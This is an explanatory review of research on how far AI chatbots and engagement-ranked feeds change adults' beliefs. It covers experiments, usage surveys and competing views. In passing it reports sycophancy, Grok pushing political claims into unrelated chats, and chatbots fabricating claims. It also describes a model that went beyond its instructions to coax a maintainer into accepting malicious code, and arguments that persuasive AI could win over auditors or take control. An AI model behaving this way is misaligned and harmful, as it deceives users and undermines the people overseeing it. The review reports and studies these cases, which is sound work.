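# Whether AI chatbots can persuade and mislead adults, and how engagement-driven platforms shape what people believe

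## What it means for a chatbot or a feed to change a belief

Many adults now get news, advice and impressions of other people from AI chatbots and social media feeds. A chatbot writes replies to what the user types, while a feed selects and orders posts by other people. Either can change what a person believes. Sometimes somebody intends this, as when a campaign sets up a chatbot to argue for its candidate. Often the change is a side effect of software that a company has tuned to please its users or keep them scrolling. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists are studying how large these effects are in adults, and whether they leave people better or worse informed.

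### How chatbots and feeds work

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a word in a passage. It assigns a probability to each possible fragment, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next.

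After that stage, a model can continue a text in almost any style, but its replies in conversation are erratic. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, often by rewarding replies that people prefer. In a common version, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a second model, called a reward model, that scores how well people would like a reply. The developer then adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring replies more likely. The chatbot's manner thus reflects what raters liked, and accuracy counts only as far as they noticed and valued it. One by-product is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes the reply less accurate or the advice worse.

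A reward model can score replies on qualities other than how much users like them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, describes one that predicted how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. The researchers built it from 56,283 political conversations between people and an LLM. At each turn of a new conversation, the LLM generated at least twelve candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the largest predicted shift. A company could use the same technique to try to increase time spent or sales.

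A feed is the scrolling list of posts in apps such as Facebook, TikTok or X. The simplest kind is a chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The big platforms mostly rely on engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how much activity each is predicted to draw from a particular user. Engagement is the industry's word for measurable activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, messages and time spent. Ranking software doesn't need to write anything to influence users, because it determines which small sample of the available posts each user sees.

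### Persuasion, manipulation and misleading

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether the reasons given are good or bad. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Some writers treat the two as opposites. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that process. The broader definition fits the experiments better because a rating scale can show that someone's view changed, but not whether the reasons were good.

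To mislead someone is to leave them with a less accurate belief, either by making false claims or by selecting and omitting true ones. Suppose a landlord tells a woman viewing an apartment that he repainted in the spring, that he has not raised the rent in three years and that the couple upstairs are quiet. All of this is true, but he does not mention that the paint covers damp. She leaves thinking the apartment is sound, so he has misled her without saying anything false. The previous tenant then shows her photographs of the mold and talks her out of signing. The tenant has persuaded her, deliberately and perhaps out of spite, and she now knows more about the apartment than she did. If the landlord had invented a rival applicant to hurry her into signing, that would have been manipulation.

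A chatbot can mislead as the landlord did, by listing eight real drawbacks of a policy and none of its benefits. It can also mislead without anyone intending it, by getting a fact wrong. A feed can mislead even when every post in it is true, if the posts at the top are not typical of the rest.

So we can't judge whether a shift in opinion is good or bad without looking at what caused it. Hackenburg and colleagues used LLMs and professional fact-checkers to count and assess 466,769 checkable claims made by the chatbots in their experiments. A conversation's claim density is the number of such claims in it, true or false. Checking claims one at a time is laborious and still incomplete, because it would have found nothing false in what the landlord said.

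Persuasion by a chatbot can also be overt or covert. In overt persuasion, the conversation is devoted to an issue and the chatbot openly argues one side. In covert persuasion, the chatbot steers the user without disclosing it, during a conversation the user began for another reason, such as planning a trip or drafting a letter. A person who can see that a chatbot is arguing a case can discount its arguments or close the window. Someone who has asked for help with a letter has no particular reason to be on guard, but may also pay little attention to a passing political remark.

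### Opinions, facts and the picture of other people

"Belief" is a loose word, and two studies can seem to conflict when they have measured different things under that name.

An opinion on an issue is a judgment, such as whether the government should raise the gasoline tax. Researchers can record which way an opinion moves, but it has no right answer to check against. A factual belief, such as how much of the price of a gallon is tax, does have one, so researchers can tell whether an influence made people more accurate. Changes in opinion and gains in accuracy don't always occur together. A driver may learn the correct figure and still oppose the increase, or may come to support it after hearing a wrong figure.

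People also have general impressions of others and of how life is going, such as how hostile the other party's voters are, whether most people can be trusted, and whether everyone else is doing better. These impressions can build up from hundreds of posts, none of which makes the general claim, so they matter more for feeds than for a nine-minute conversation about one policy. Researchers can check some of them for norm misperceptions, which are mistaken beliefs about what other people commonly do or approve of. For example, they can ask people to guess what share of the other party's voters approve of political violence, and then ask those voters. Other impressions have no true value to compare with, as with affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Someone who gives their own side 80 out of 100 and the other side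 25 has a gap of 55. A study can show that the gap grew, but whether 55 is too much is a question of values.

### How experiments measure the change

The studies by Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual procedure. British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a series of statements on a political issue. They then had a conversation of two to ten turns with an LLM that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterward, the participants rated the statements again.

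The change between a person's first and second ratings is an unreliable measure of persuasion, because people give somewhat different answers when they see a question twice. Some have thought about it in the meantime, and those who began with an extreme answer tend to drift toward the middle. Researchers therefore add a control group, which answers the same questions without the persuasion, and assign people to the groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in age, party loyalty and stubbornness, so a difference in their final averages larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. In the British experiments, the control group had no persuasive conversation. A common refinement is to have the control group talk to the same chatbot about a neutral subject, which removes any effect of simply chatting with a machine for nine minutes. Researchers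 still use the first ratings to subtract differences that existed from the start.

Suppose at the end the controls average 50 and the treated people average 58. The effect is 8 percentage points (pp). To compare it with a study that used another scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far individual answers typically fall from their average. If the SD is 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. If another study used a scale from 1 to 7 and found a difference of half a point with an SD of 1.6, its effect would be 0.31 SD, which is practically the same.

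An effect of 8 pp means that people moved an average of 8 points on a hundred-point scale, not that 8% of them changed their minds. Everyone may have moved 8 points, or one person in five may have moved 40 while the rest stayed put. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. Percentage points also describe changes in shares of people, so a rise from 9% to 15% of adults is a rise of 6 pp. Relative figures can make a small gap sound large. If one chatbot moves people 8 pp and another moves them 10 pp, the second is "25% more persuasive", though the difference is two points on the hundred-point scale.

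An average is more reliable when it is based on more people. With a spread of 25 percentage points and *n* people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 25 × √(2/*n*). For 100 people per group, that is about 3.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval around an effect of 8 points runs from roughly 1 to 15. For 2,500 per group, it runs from 6.6 to 9.4. Sample size matters most when a study finds no effect, because a small study can easily miss an effect of several points, whereas a null result from a large study rules out most effects of that size.

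A change in belief measured a minute after the conversation could also fade within days. Researchers check by contacting the participants again, as Hackenburg and colleagues did after a month in one of their studies. If the controls in the worked example still averaged 50 by then and the treated people had fallen back to 53, three of the original eight points, or 38%, would have lasted. Some participants drop out before the follow-up, which can bias the estimate if the dropouts in one group differ from those in the other.

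Even well-designed studies have weaknesses. Participants are usually paid, they know they are in a study, and a few may report agreement because they guess the researchers want it. Their ratings are also only indirect evidence of how they would vote or what they would buy.

### Being offered an influence and receiving it

Researchers can randomly assign who is offered a chatbot or feed, but they can't make people use it. Suppose a campaign sends a link to a persuasive chatbot to 10,000 voters chosen at random, sends nothing to another 10,000, and finds that one recipient in four opens it. If the conversation moves those who have it by 8 percentage points and an unopened link does nothing, the two groups will differ by only 2 points on average. That 2-point difference is the effect of being offered the conversation. Dividing it by the share who opened the link gives the effect of having the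 conversation, which is 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 points.

Comparing the people who opened the link with everyone else would be a mistake, because they chose to open it and probably already cared more about politics. Feed experiments have the same problem. People whom researchers move to a chronological feed may open the app less or spend the evening on a different one, so the change they experience can differ in size from the change the researchers assigned.

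In a typical chatbot experiment, nearly everyone receives the treatment because the researchers pay them to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues required at least two turns of conversation for the basic fee. People outside the laboratory aren't paid to take part, and Simon argues that persuading them is the "easy" part and getting their attention is harder. How much an effect matters therefore depends partly on how many people it can reach.

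### How many adults use chatbots and feeds

About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* breaks this down into 24% who use them every day, 25% who use them less often and 51% who do not use them. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, compared with 28% of older adults. About four in ten adults search for information with chatbots, and one in ten turn to them for emotional support. More adults read AI-written text than use chatbots, since six in ten say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

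News is a smaller but growing use of chatbots. In August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before, and only 3% did so often, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). Pew's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), which draws on the same August survey, reports that 59% got news from social media at least sometimes and 26% did so often. Facebook leads, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there, followed by YouTube (34%), Instagram (23%) and TikTok (20%). The surveys rely on people's own reports and do not separate news that a ranking system showed people from news they looked for.

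The pattern is similar elsewhere. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 countries and territories, found that social media and video networks had overtaken news organizations' own websites and apps as a source of news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports the shares as 54% for social media and video networks, 52% for television, and 51% for news organizations' websites and apps. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford, which houses the institute. The survey questioned almost 100,000 people online, so it misses people who don't use the internet.

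Even fewer adults use chatbots for politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of US adults were using them for that purpose shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. On the generous assumption that every one of them had a conversation that moved an opinion by 8 percentage points in the same direction, and that nobody else moved, the average over all adults would shift by 0.64 points. A feed that reached the 59% who get news from social media would need to move each of them by only about 1 point to match that.

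## Four views of the danger

That comparison depends on the size of an effect and how many people it reaches. Researchers disagree about both, and some think shifts on a rating scale are the wrong thing to measure. Their views fall into four rough groups. Some think conversational AI will give whoever builds or controls the best systems a new power over opinion. Skeptics reply that people seldom have, or want, the kind of conversation in which AI could persuade them. A third group blames companies for optimizing their software to hold attention, which they think distorts people's picture of life without anyone trying to persuade them. Others, including several researchers who have measured how persuasive chatbots are, hope that talking to an AI can correct false beliefs.

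### A new power over opinion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote on X that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence surpassed that of humans, and that this might have "very strange outcomes". The one-sentence post gave no reasons. Tadepalli (2026), who quotes it in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes it as a sign that people at the top of the industry share the worry. The order Altman predicted is alarming because people would be taking advice from a machine that argued better than any human while its judgment was no better than theirs.

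*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller argument. The team, which includes Christopher Summerfield, works mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They note that rival sides settle many public decisions by competing to persuade the same people, as in a close election, a lobbying fight or a fundraising drive. The outcome depends on the difference between the sides, so even a modest advantage can decide it. Until now that advantage has come from human motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill. If an AI can out-argue the best people a campaign could hire, the result may depend on who has the better AI, and a side with a weak case could beat a side with a strong one.

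The team describes two ways this could concentrate influence. The simpler one is that large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments get the best systems first and use them to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. The other is that power would go to the company supplying the model, even if everyone had equal access to it. If both sides in a referendum used the same model, for example, its supplier would decide which positions it would argue for, and could make it argue a little more forcefully for one side.

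If persuasiveness grows mainly with the size of a model, it favors the few organizations that can afford the largest ones. In their 2025 paper on the levers of persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues raised an almost opposite possibility. If inexpensive extra training can make a small model persuasive, anyone with a laptop could run one, including people who operate fake accounts for money or for a foreign government. A rule that reduces one of these dangers could make the other worse. Withholding powerful models from the public, for instance, limits the number of propagandists but strengthens the companies that hold the models.

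An AI can be dangerous even if it is no more persuasive than a human. Influence campaigns and scams have always needed workers, who have to be paid and who sometimes expose the operation to reporters. Software that argues only as well as an average employee, but can hold a hundred thousand conversations at once, removes the need for those workers.

Private conversations are also hard for outsiders to inspect, whereas rivals and journalists can watch a television advertisement and answer it. The essay *Believe Me*, from a newsletter about the news business, points out that everyone can get a different story when AI stands between people and the news, and asks who could audit what people see. It is less concerned with fakes, which others can at least debunk, than with accounts that contain no false facts but leave out what matters. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at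 Political Persuasion*, Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, asks how anyone could detect a model that its makers had designed around an antidemocratic ideology. Chaudhary and Penn (2024) also consider the computing infrastructure behind chatbots. They argue that language models can both pollute the information around people and make it more uniform, and that either effect can serve as a means of control.

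In all these versions a human being gives the orders. Another version drops that assumption. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organization Forethought, sets out the case in steps:

1. AI's ability to influence people is already well within the human range.
2. It can go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Many of the earliest and most probable ways for AI systems to take control from humans depend on it.
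4. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs during a period when decisions matter unusually much, or by fixing in place preferences that people would have dropped after better reflection.
5. So people should do much more to counter it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention a narrower form of the same risk, in which a system with the wrong goals wins over the people who audit it. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a small example, in which a model went beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity challenge and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

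The argument about elections depends on two assumptions. The first is that the advantage AI has shown in paid conversations survives in real campaigns, where the audience can leave. The second is that rivals cannot cancel it out, either because they lack equally good systems or because the supplier favors one side. Linch's takeover scenario assumes less, because an auditor or a software maintainer is already reading what the AI writes, and persuading one such person may be enough.

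According to the first version of the paper on expert persuaders, the open question was now "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted the line in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), and added that declining to choose what to do with the technology is also a choice. People at AI companies have an interest in describing their products as powerful. Their warnings may still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to their arguments than to their prominence.

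### Why skeptics expect much less

Skeptics mostly accept that chatbots can persuade people in experiments, but they have doubts about how persuasive chatbots are in everyday life. They begin their case with the history of mass persuasion.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, look back at 2023 and 2024, when countries with nearly half the world's population held elections and commentators predicted widespread AI-made deception. They judge that AI mattered far less than familiar influences such as politicians willing to lie. Their explanation would apply to any persuasive technology. Many voters acquire a party loyalty early in life and interpret later information through it. They usually move a little toward new evidence, but rarely far enough to change their vote. Campaigns spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a series of field experiments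 in which political advertising and canvassing had effects close to zero.

Simon and Altay explain why so many people expect the opposite by pointing to the third-person effect, the tendency to think that propaganda works on other people more than on oneself. They also see a recurring cycle in which each new medium sets off a public panic that later looks excessive. That pattern is useful as a starting guess, but it can't show that a particular new medium is harmless. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can also answer the objection a voter has just raised, which is the difference that matters most here.

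Another part of their account could support either side. Large numbers of people sometimes change their minds almost overnight, as they did on learning that Queen Elizabeth II had died or that Russia had invaded Ukraine, because they trusted the sources and the sources agreed. On this account, trust allows persuasion to work at scale, and people learn from experience which sources are reliable. If chatbots earn that kind of trust by being right about recipes and tax forms, they could persuade voters more easily than they can today.

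The argument about attention is separate and doesn't assume that people are hard to persuade. Simon calls the obstacles to real-world influence "bottlenecks." He cites an estimate by the political scientist Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with an LLM costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating arguments with an LLM costs almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is only a quarter to a half.

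Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, apply this reasoning to a company that wants to influence its own users secretly. Persuasion requires people to receive a message and then accept it. Outside a paid experiment, users receive the message only if they raise a related subject and the chatbot can work the message in without sounding odd. Most people ask about things like cooking, code or health, so a related subject seldom comes up.

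A company could tell its chatbot to bring up politics anyway. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People who fear a new power over opinion see in the episode what a change to a chatbot's standing instructions could do to millions of conversations. Velez and colleagues also see in it a risk for the company, because users who notice a chatbot raising a subject unprompted may use it less. If a company steers users strongly enough to change their opinions, it will lose customers and attract regulators, but steering too gentle to be noticed will probably have little effect. This reasoning fits their own field experiment, in which covert steering barely moved opinions.

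Velez and colleagues are also more hopeful about inspection than *Believe Me* is. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can send the same questions every week and see whether the answers become more political. This audit would catch a change in the chatbot's instructions that applied to all users, but it would have more trouble with a system that behaved differently only toward certain users.

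Tadepalli doubts that chatbots are superhuman persuaders outside the laboratory. He calls the published studies "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants have volunteered their attention and tend to treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. Every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use these systems, so if they were that persuasive, he expects we would see the results by now. He looked at the 2026 midterm elections and at foreign influence operations and found no sign of them. This is decent evidence against an overwhelming effect, but a small one could go unnoticed because election polls miss by several points for many other reasons. His claim also covers only direct persuasion, not what an AI could do if it controlled a platform's recommendations.

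The skeptical case therefore rests mainly on how people use chatbots now. It would weaken if people came to discuss politics with chatbots as readily as they now ask them about recipes. Velez and colleagues themselves say today's experiments might understate the risk, because a familiar chatbot that remembers its user could be more convincing than an unfamiliar one in a survey, and it could repeat its message over weeks. They also note that a small effect could matter in a close election.

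### Distortion that nobody intends

In both of these views, somebody wants to change minds. Critics of the attention business think this leaves out the larger problem. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, has argued for more than a decade that companies that sell advertising compete for people's time, and that this competition rewards whatever people find hardest to stop using. If a company ranks posts by predicted engagement, and people respond more strongly to some kinds of posts than to others, users can come to think that their neighbors are hateful or that everyone else is richer, even if nobody at the company wants them to.

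William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, explains the next step by the way people learn what is normal, which is by watching others. They pay special attention to high-status people, to members of their own group and to anything moral or emotional. This habit is useful in a village or an office, where such signals are fairly rare and usually matter. Software that ranks posts by engagement shows people many more of them, so users who assume their feed is representative conclude that other people are angrier and more extreme than they are.

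One reply is that the feed gives people what they want. *Don't Panic (Yet)* makes the related point that people actively look for material that suits their existing beliefs. Smitha Milli, a computer scientist who studies ranking systems, answers that engagement records what people react to, which can differ from what they would choose if asked. For example, a man might spend forty minutes reading a quarrel between two strangers and later regret it. The ranking software would record his attention and select more quarrels to show him.

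Ranking also changes what people post. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative ways of ordering posts on several platforms. The project's paper *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that journalists and politicians would adapt their work to a different ranking system, as they have presumably adapted to the present one. It adds that less polarized people share material that is less polarizing, so changing some users' feeds would also change what others see. If this is right, experiments that alter the feeds of a few thousand people miss part of the effect, because everyone else keeps posting for the old system.

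Stray's team also argues that a healthier feed need not cost a platform money. Improving the feed would have to reduce profit only if the platform had already found the best available combination of profit and public benefit, and the team sees no reason to assume that every platform has. Stray is more hopeful on this point than critics who think the advertising business itself has to change, and the difference affects what each would ask lawmakers to do.

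The same reasoning applies to chatbots. If a company trains a chatbot on what users like, and later on how long they stay or what they buy, its replies could drift toward flattery or salesmanship without anyone choosing that outcome. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) adds that people already write web pages to rank well in search engines, and may increasingly write to be included in AI models' answers.

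This kind of problem is hard to police. There may be no liar to expose and no false post to remove, and a law against manipulation would not apply if nobody had deceived anyone. But the argument depends on three assumptions, each of which could be wrong. The first is that engaging posts differ from typical ones because of the ranking, rather than because angry people post more. The second is that users treat what they see as evidence about the world outside the app, though they may well know that a feed gives a distorted picture. The third is that the resulting errors are larger than those people would get anyway from television, gossip or a chronological feed.

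### Dialogue as a way to correct false beliefs

The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand are known for experiments in which talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The hopeful view rests partly on those experiments and partly on general reasoning about what happens when arguments become easy to produce.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, first explain why AI persuasion might favor the truth, then test the argument. People are less gullible than many assume, and strong arguments move them more than weak ones. True claims generally have more and better evidence behind them than false ones, but until recently, finding that evidence and fitting it to one person's doubts took more time and knowledge than most people had. Someone who thinks the moon landing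 was a hoax usually has particular reasons, perhaps about shadows or a waving flag. Few of their friends can answer those points, but an AI can, and patiently. Once anyone can produce arguments with almost no effort, the quality of the arguments should matter more.

The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* makes a similar case about public debate. It responds to the worry that people will use AI to make empty arguments sound good. If everyone can do that, it argues, sounding good will no longer distinguish one side from the other, and readers who are open to persuasion will have to judge the arguments themselves. Ethan Porter of George Washington University is encouraged by the experiments on political persuasion. He told Scientific American that facts and evidence can "form the bedrock of successful persuasion", whereas some pessimists had thought that people reject facts that conflict with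 their prior beliefs.

Another fair point for the hopeful view is that a chatbot should be compared with whatever it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues argue this in the paper on expert persuaders, noting that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. Critics often compare chatbots with a perfectly accurate and balanced source, but a chatbot that gets one claim in ten wrong might still improve on a leaflet. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals.

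Costello and colleagues also give the main objection to their own hopes, which is that an argument may need only claims that look like facts to persuade people. Unlike honest speakers, liars can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, welcomes the finding that evidence persuades people better than emotion or group loyalty does, but adds that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". Hackenburg and colleagues observe that even a flood of honest claims could leave listeners unable to tell which of them matter.

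As the title of their paper suggests, Costello and colleagues now think that AI can favor accurate beliefs if somebody constrains it to tell the truth. This is a weaker hope than that truth has a natural advantage. It places much of the responsibility on the people who build and instruct the systems, including the suppliers whose power over opinion others fear.

Scarce attention is a problem for the hopeful view too. A person who is sure that the moon landing was a hoax has little reason to ask a chatbot to talk him out of it. Simon says that the bottlenecks will limit persuasive AI "for good and ill". It is inconsistent to dismiss the danger because nobody listens to chatbots and still expect them to rid a country of conspiracy theories.

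### People who hold more than one view

Few of these researchers fit a single group. Rand, for example, has helped lead the work on correcting false beliefs, and he is also a senior author of the 2025 study of what makes chatbots persuasive, in which he and his colleagues warned of a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. He told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence for its side "has to start grasping at straws and making up claims". Both his hope and his worry come from the idea that information is what persuades people.

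The researchers who fear a new power over opinion also accept much of the skeptical case. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that the main obstacle to changing behavior with AI may be getting people to see or engage with it at all. Their paper on expert persuaders lists further barriers. For example, platforms can demand proof of identity, and people may learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as machine-made, though the researchers think the evidence for the second barrier is weak so far.

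Linch accepts the skeptics' description of the present but rejects their conclusion about the future. Two months before the essay on superhuman persuasion, Linch (2026) argued in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI's advantage over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab. Linch also counts building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies as persuasion, so a null result for political chat matters less to Linch's view than to Tadepalli's. The older essay *Risks from AI persuasion* treats persuasive AI as a serious danger but considers fears about persuasion on social media overblown, so it would agree with the skeptics about feeds but not about future chatbots.

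*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) connects the hopeful view with the fear of power. Binder thinks most persuasion is honest, in that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. He compares the persuader to a dealer in a stock market, who makes money by letting other people trade when they want to. An AI could be extraordinarily good at finding actions that benefit both its listener and its owner. Even if every listener gained, the owner would have a superhuman ability to get people to do things. If he is right, making AI truthful would prevent deception but leave the owner with much of that power. His argument applies less well to elections, where one voter has little to gain personally from changing sides and the two campaigns cannot both win.

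### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to eight questions, and the answer to each would strengthen some views and weaken others.

1. How far does one conversation move an adult's opinion, and how long does the change last? The fear of a new power needs a large effect, bigger than a skilled human's. Skeptics can concede one and lose little.
2. What makes chatbots persuasive, and do false claims work as well as true ones? If the largest models persuade best, power goes to those who can afford them, and if cheap training is enough, it spreads. If false claims work equally well, hopes for dialogue depend on the rules developers set.
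3. Do chatbots change opinions in everyday use? Skeptics have staked the most on this, because they accept that chatbots persuade people in experiments.
4. Why do feeds ranked by engagement show more negative content? The software, the users' tastes and the people who post could each be responsible, and only the first would clearly support the case against ranking.
5. What do ranked feeds do to users' opinions and to their picture of other people? Critics of the attention business can accept small effects on policy opinions if the effects on how people see one another are large.
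6. Do companies reward chatbots for pleasing users instead of informing them? If so, the problem of feeds has already reached chatbots, and a chatbot that ought to correct a false belief may agree with it.
7. Could chatbots and feeds strengthen each other's influence? A feed has the audience that a chatbot lacks, so a combination of the two might get around the skeptics' main objection.
8. Can better design and rules reduce the harm, and at what cost? Stray thinks that platforms can improve their feeds without losing engagement, and Costello and colleagues think that developers can hold a model to the truth. Neither proposal would settle who decides what an honest and persuasive AI argues for.

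## How far one conversation moves an adult's opinion

### Voters and candidates

Most voters already have firm views about presidential candidates, so changing those views is a hard test of persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran this test during the 2024 US campaign and published the results in Nature in December 2025, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers had told the chatbot to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to each person's stated political preferences. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

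The American conversations moved people two or three points toward the chatbot's candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports nearly four points. The two figures probably cover different people, since those who initially opposed a candidate moved more than those who already leaned toward that candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports much larger shifts, of about ten points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and Vargiu and Nai report a double-digit effect in Massachusetts.

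One plausible reason for the gap is that Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris, while probably few people in Massachusetts had thought as much about psychedelics. This explanation fits Canada and Poland less well, unless weaker party loyalties there left voters more open to changing their minds. Conversations about a candidate's policies also persuaded people more than conversations about personality, perhaps because voters know less about policies.

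Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots' effect looks several times larger, but it is measured in points on a rating scale rather than in votes. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises by three points will almost always still vote for Trump, so the effect on votes is likely to be smaller. About a third of the shift in ratings remained a month later.

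The researchers also checked thousands of the chatbots' statements. Most were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. This held across different language models, all of which were instructed to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suspect an imbalance in what the models have learned. If they are right, two campaigns using the same chatbot honestly could still mislead voters to different degrees. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University quoted in Science News, called persuasive fabrications of this kind "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

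### Against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertising from other researchers' experiments, which had different participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested chatbots and advertising in the same experiment, with 12,988 Americans recruited in August 2025. Some watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others had a text conversation with a chatbot that argued for the same policy, and a placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics. Compared with the placebo group, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5 points.

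The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced that video with a blank page. They instead used a figure from their own earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two sets of participants. The chatbots again had the larger effect, 13.6 pp against 5.9 pp, but this comparison is weaker evidence.

These numbers are changes in the share of people who agree, so they can't be compared with the two or three points in the US election experiment. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counts as much as someone who makes a larger shift to agreement. The comparison with the video advertisement also doesn't adjust for time. The chatbot wrote 614 words in the median conversation, while a speaker says perhaps 150 words a minute. The advertisement may have persuaded people more per second, which would matter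 to a campaign that has to pay for attention.

In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models, on another 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's own view. Averaged over both issues and both sides, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people from support to non-support or the reverse, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied so much by issue and side. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are tighter, and chance would not easily produce the gap there between Claude's 16.7 pp and Grok's 10.7 pp. The choice of supplier therefore makes some difference, though even Grok 4, the weakest model on immigration in August, had a larger effect than the advertisement (18.8 pp against 13.5 pp).

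All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side. The researchers gave each person the side they disagreed with, so people with conservative views on these issues heard the liberal arguments, and vice versa. The models may argue the liberal side better, or conservatives who sign up for paid surveys may be easier to persuade.

Chatbots' advantage over human persuaders is recent. In the earlier experiment by Chen's group, which used an older Claude model, chatbots and human advertisements did about equally well. Tadepalli describes a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled the results of seven studies and also found AI and humans equally persuasive on average. Results depended heavily on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

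### Against debaters and canvassers

Beating a video is weak evidence that AI can beat skilled people, who can respond to what someone says. Hackenburg and colleagues' paper on expert persuaders compared AI with progressively stronger human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which it was, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

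| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
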